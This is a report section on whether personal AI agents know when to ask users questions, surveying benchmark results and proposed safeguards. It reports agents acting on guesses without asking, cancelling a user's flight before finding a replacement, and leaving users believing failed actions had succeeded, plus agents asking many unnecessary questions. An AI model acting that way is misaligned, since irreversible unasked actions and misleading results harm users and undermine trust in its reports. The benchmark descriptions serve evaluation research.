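For personal agents, the argument implies that new users should get the most say and long-standing users the least. That makes sense for booking hotel rooms, but less so for large or irreversible decisions, which the user may want to make herself however well the agent knows her. A fixed rule, such as always getting approval before spending money, avoids this problem because it applies however confident the agent is. But it requires some attention from every user, and it works only if the agent presents the decision honestly.

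In *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose an assistance game for deciding which personal data to use. The agent explains what it would gain from, say, reading old conversations, learns from the user's reply, and asks again only when it is very uncertain or the situation is new. This could spare users many permission requests, but their privacy would depend on the agent recognizing when it is uncertain, which the researchers haven't tested.

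### Do agents know when to ask?

In recent tests, most agents asked too few questions, and often about the wrong things. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Ohio State University, gives agents 130 vague requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone, along with a history of 3,051 events from the life of an invented user called Jordan. Some details missing from the requests are in that history, such as Jordan's usual restaurant. The agent can get others, such as how many people are coming tomorrow, only by asking Jordan, who is played by a language model.

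| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Necessary details it asked for | Requests for information that were necessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 24% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 11% | 71% |

Opus completed 92% of the required actions, so it rarely had trouble operating the phone. Agents failed in two main ways on details that only Jordan knew. Sometimes they didn't notice there was a choice to make, and one agent booked a trip on the dates the app had already filled in. Other times they noticed the choice but guessed instead of asking. Qwen 3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning and then decided not to.

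As Ning and colleagues gave that model more of Jordan's history, it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but the share of necessary details it asked about also fell, from 34% to 21%. Having the 50 most relevant events made it much better at inferring Jordan's habits, and the full history brought no further improvement. An agent with a lot of data about a user may therefore infer her habits well but too readily act on them without asking whether they apply that day.

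Models also differ greatly in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 office tasks, each missing some information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When a model asked, it was on average almost halfway through the task.

The tests so far concern missing details, but *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of reasons not to act, including contradictory instructions and broken tools. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one respect, so that the agent should act in one and stop or ask in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at recognizing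 when to stop, so more capable agents won't necessarily be better at stopping when they should.

Asking the user more questions doesn't help if the agent mishandles the answers. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested agents that knew nothing about their users. Simulated people of different ages and backgrounds requested the same 74 tasks in their own words. Average completion fell from 69% with the original, precise instructions to 44% with these requests. It was 50% for domain experts and 40% for older people, who left more unsaid. But in 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user raised and still got something wrong. Only 17% lost points solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement.

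The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out. Li and colleagues then made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before each task, but its completion rate on the simulated users' requests didn't improve, going from 43.4% to 42.1%. Showing the model the user's profile didn't solve the problem either, and for older users it lowered scores on information tasks by seven points.

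Completion is an imperfect measure of service here because it covers only the original task. In 11% of the cases that lost points, the user had asked the agent to stop for a review and it did. Users' answers to questions could also add wishes that weren't in the original task. Still, many of these users had told the agent what they wanted and didn't get it, and more personal data wouldn't fix that.

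### Safeguards against over-extrapolation

Ning and colleagues added a separate step before each task, in which agents listed what they couldn't determine from the history and asked about it. With this step, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85% of the necessary details instead of 26%, and the share of tasks it completed fully correctly rose from 39% to 54%. But it also asked more than one question per task on average, up from about one in every four tasks, and over half of its requests for information were unnecessary. The extra questions are probably worthwhile for booking a holiday but not for ordering a taxi.

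**Questions during the work.** An agent may notice some gaps in its information only after it starts a task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on coding and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing information when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. Even with exploration, it solved 39% of these tasks, compared with 91% when it had all the information from the start. They also trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones, after which it asked better questions and completed more tasks. The improvement carried over between coding and databases, but nobody has shown that it extends to questions about personal taste.

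An agent can protect a user it knows little about by checking before it commits to an action. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a flight, find no suitable replacement, and then report that they couldn't rebook. Admitting the failure doesn't restore the user's seat. An agent should look for the new flight before cancelling the old one. This check needs no personal data, so it protects new users as well as old ones. The evidence for it is the harm that agents did by acting in the wrong order, not a trial of the safeguard itself.

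An agent can require stronger evidence that a personal fact is useful before relying on it. Agents started treating a user as rich after just two emails, and a language model adjusted its guess about credit cards for facts that hardly mattered. Developers can test whether a fact is useful by predicting people's real choices with and without it. If it doesn't improve the predictions, they can have the agent ignore it for that kind of decision. Arcanjo and colleagues' data show that this comparison is possible with a few hundred people. It would catch facts that are useless on average, but not cases where a usually helpful fact misleads the agent about a particular user.

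A user can set a firm limit, such as a price cap, in a few words and without revealing anything else about herself. With most capable models, a price cap nearly eliminated the difference between flights for rich and poor users. But the user has to know what limit is reasonable, which is harder for a first pension than for a flight.

An agent can help a user notice its mistakes by showing her what actually happened. In Li and colleagues' test, simulated users who relied on what the agent delivered believed that 56% of failed actions had succeeded. The figure fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the website. After booking something, an agent could show the user the actual booking beside her request and mark the details it assumed. Real people may check less carefully than simulated ones, especially after many correct bookings.

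Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when an answer relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct those preferences. They didn't test how many errors this would catch. It should work better for errors a user can recognize from a single sentence, such as a wrong home city, than for a wrong guess about how the user weighs price against comfort.
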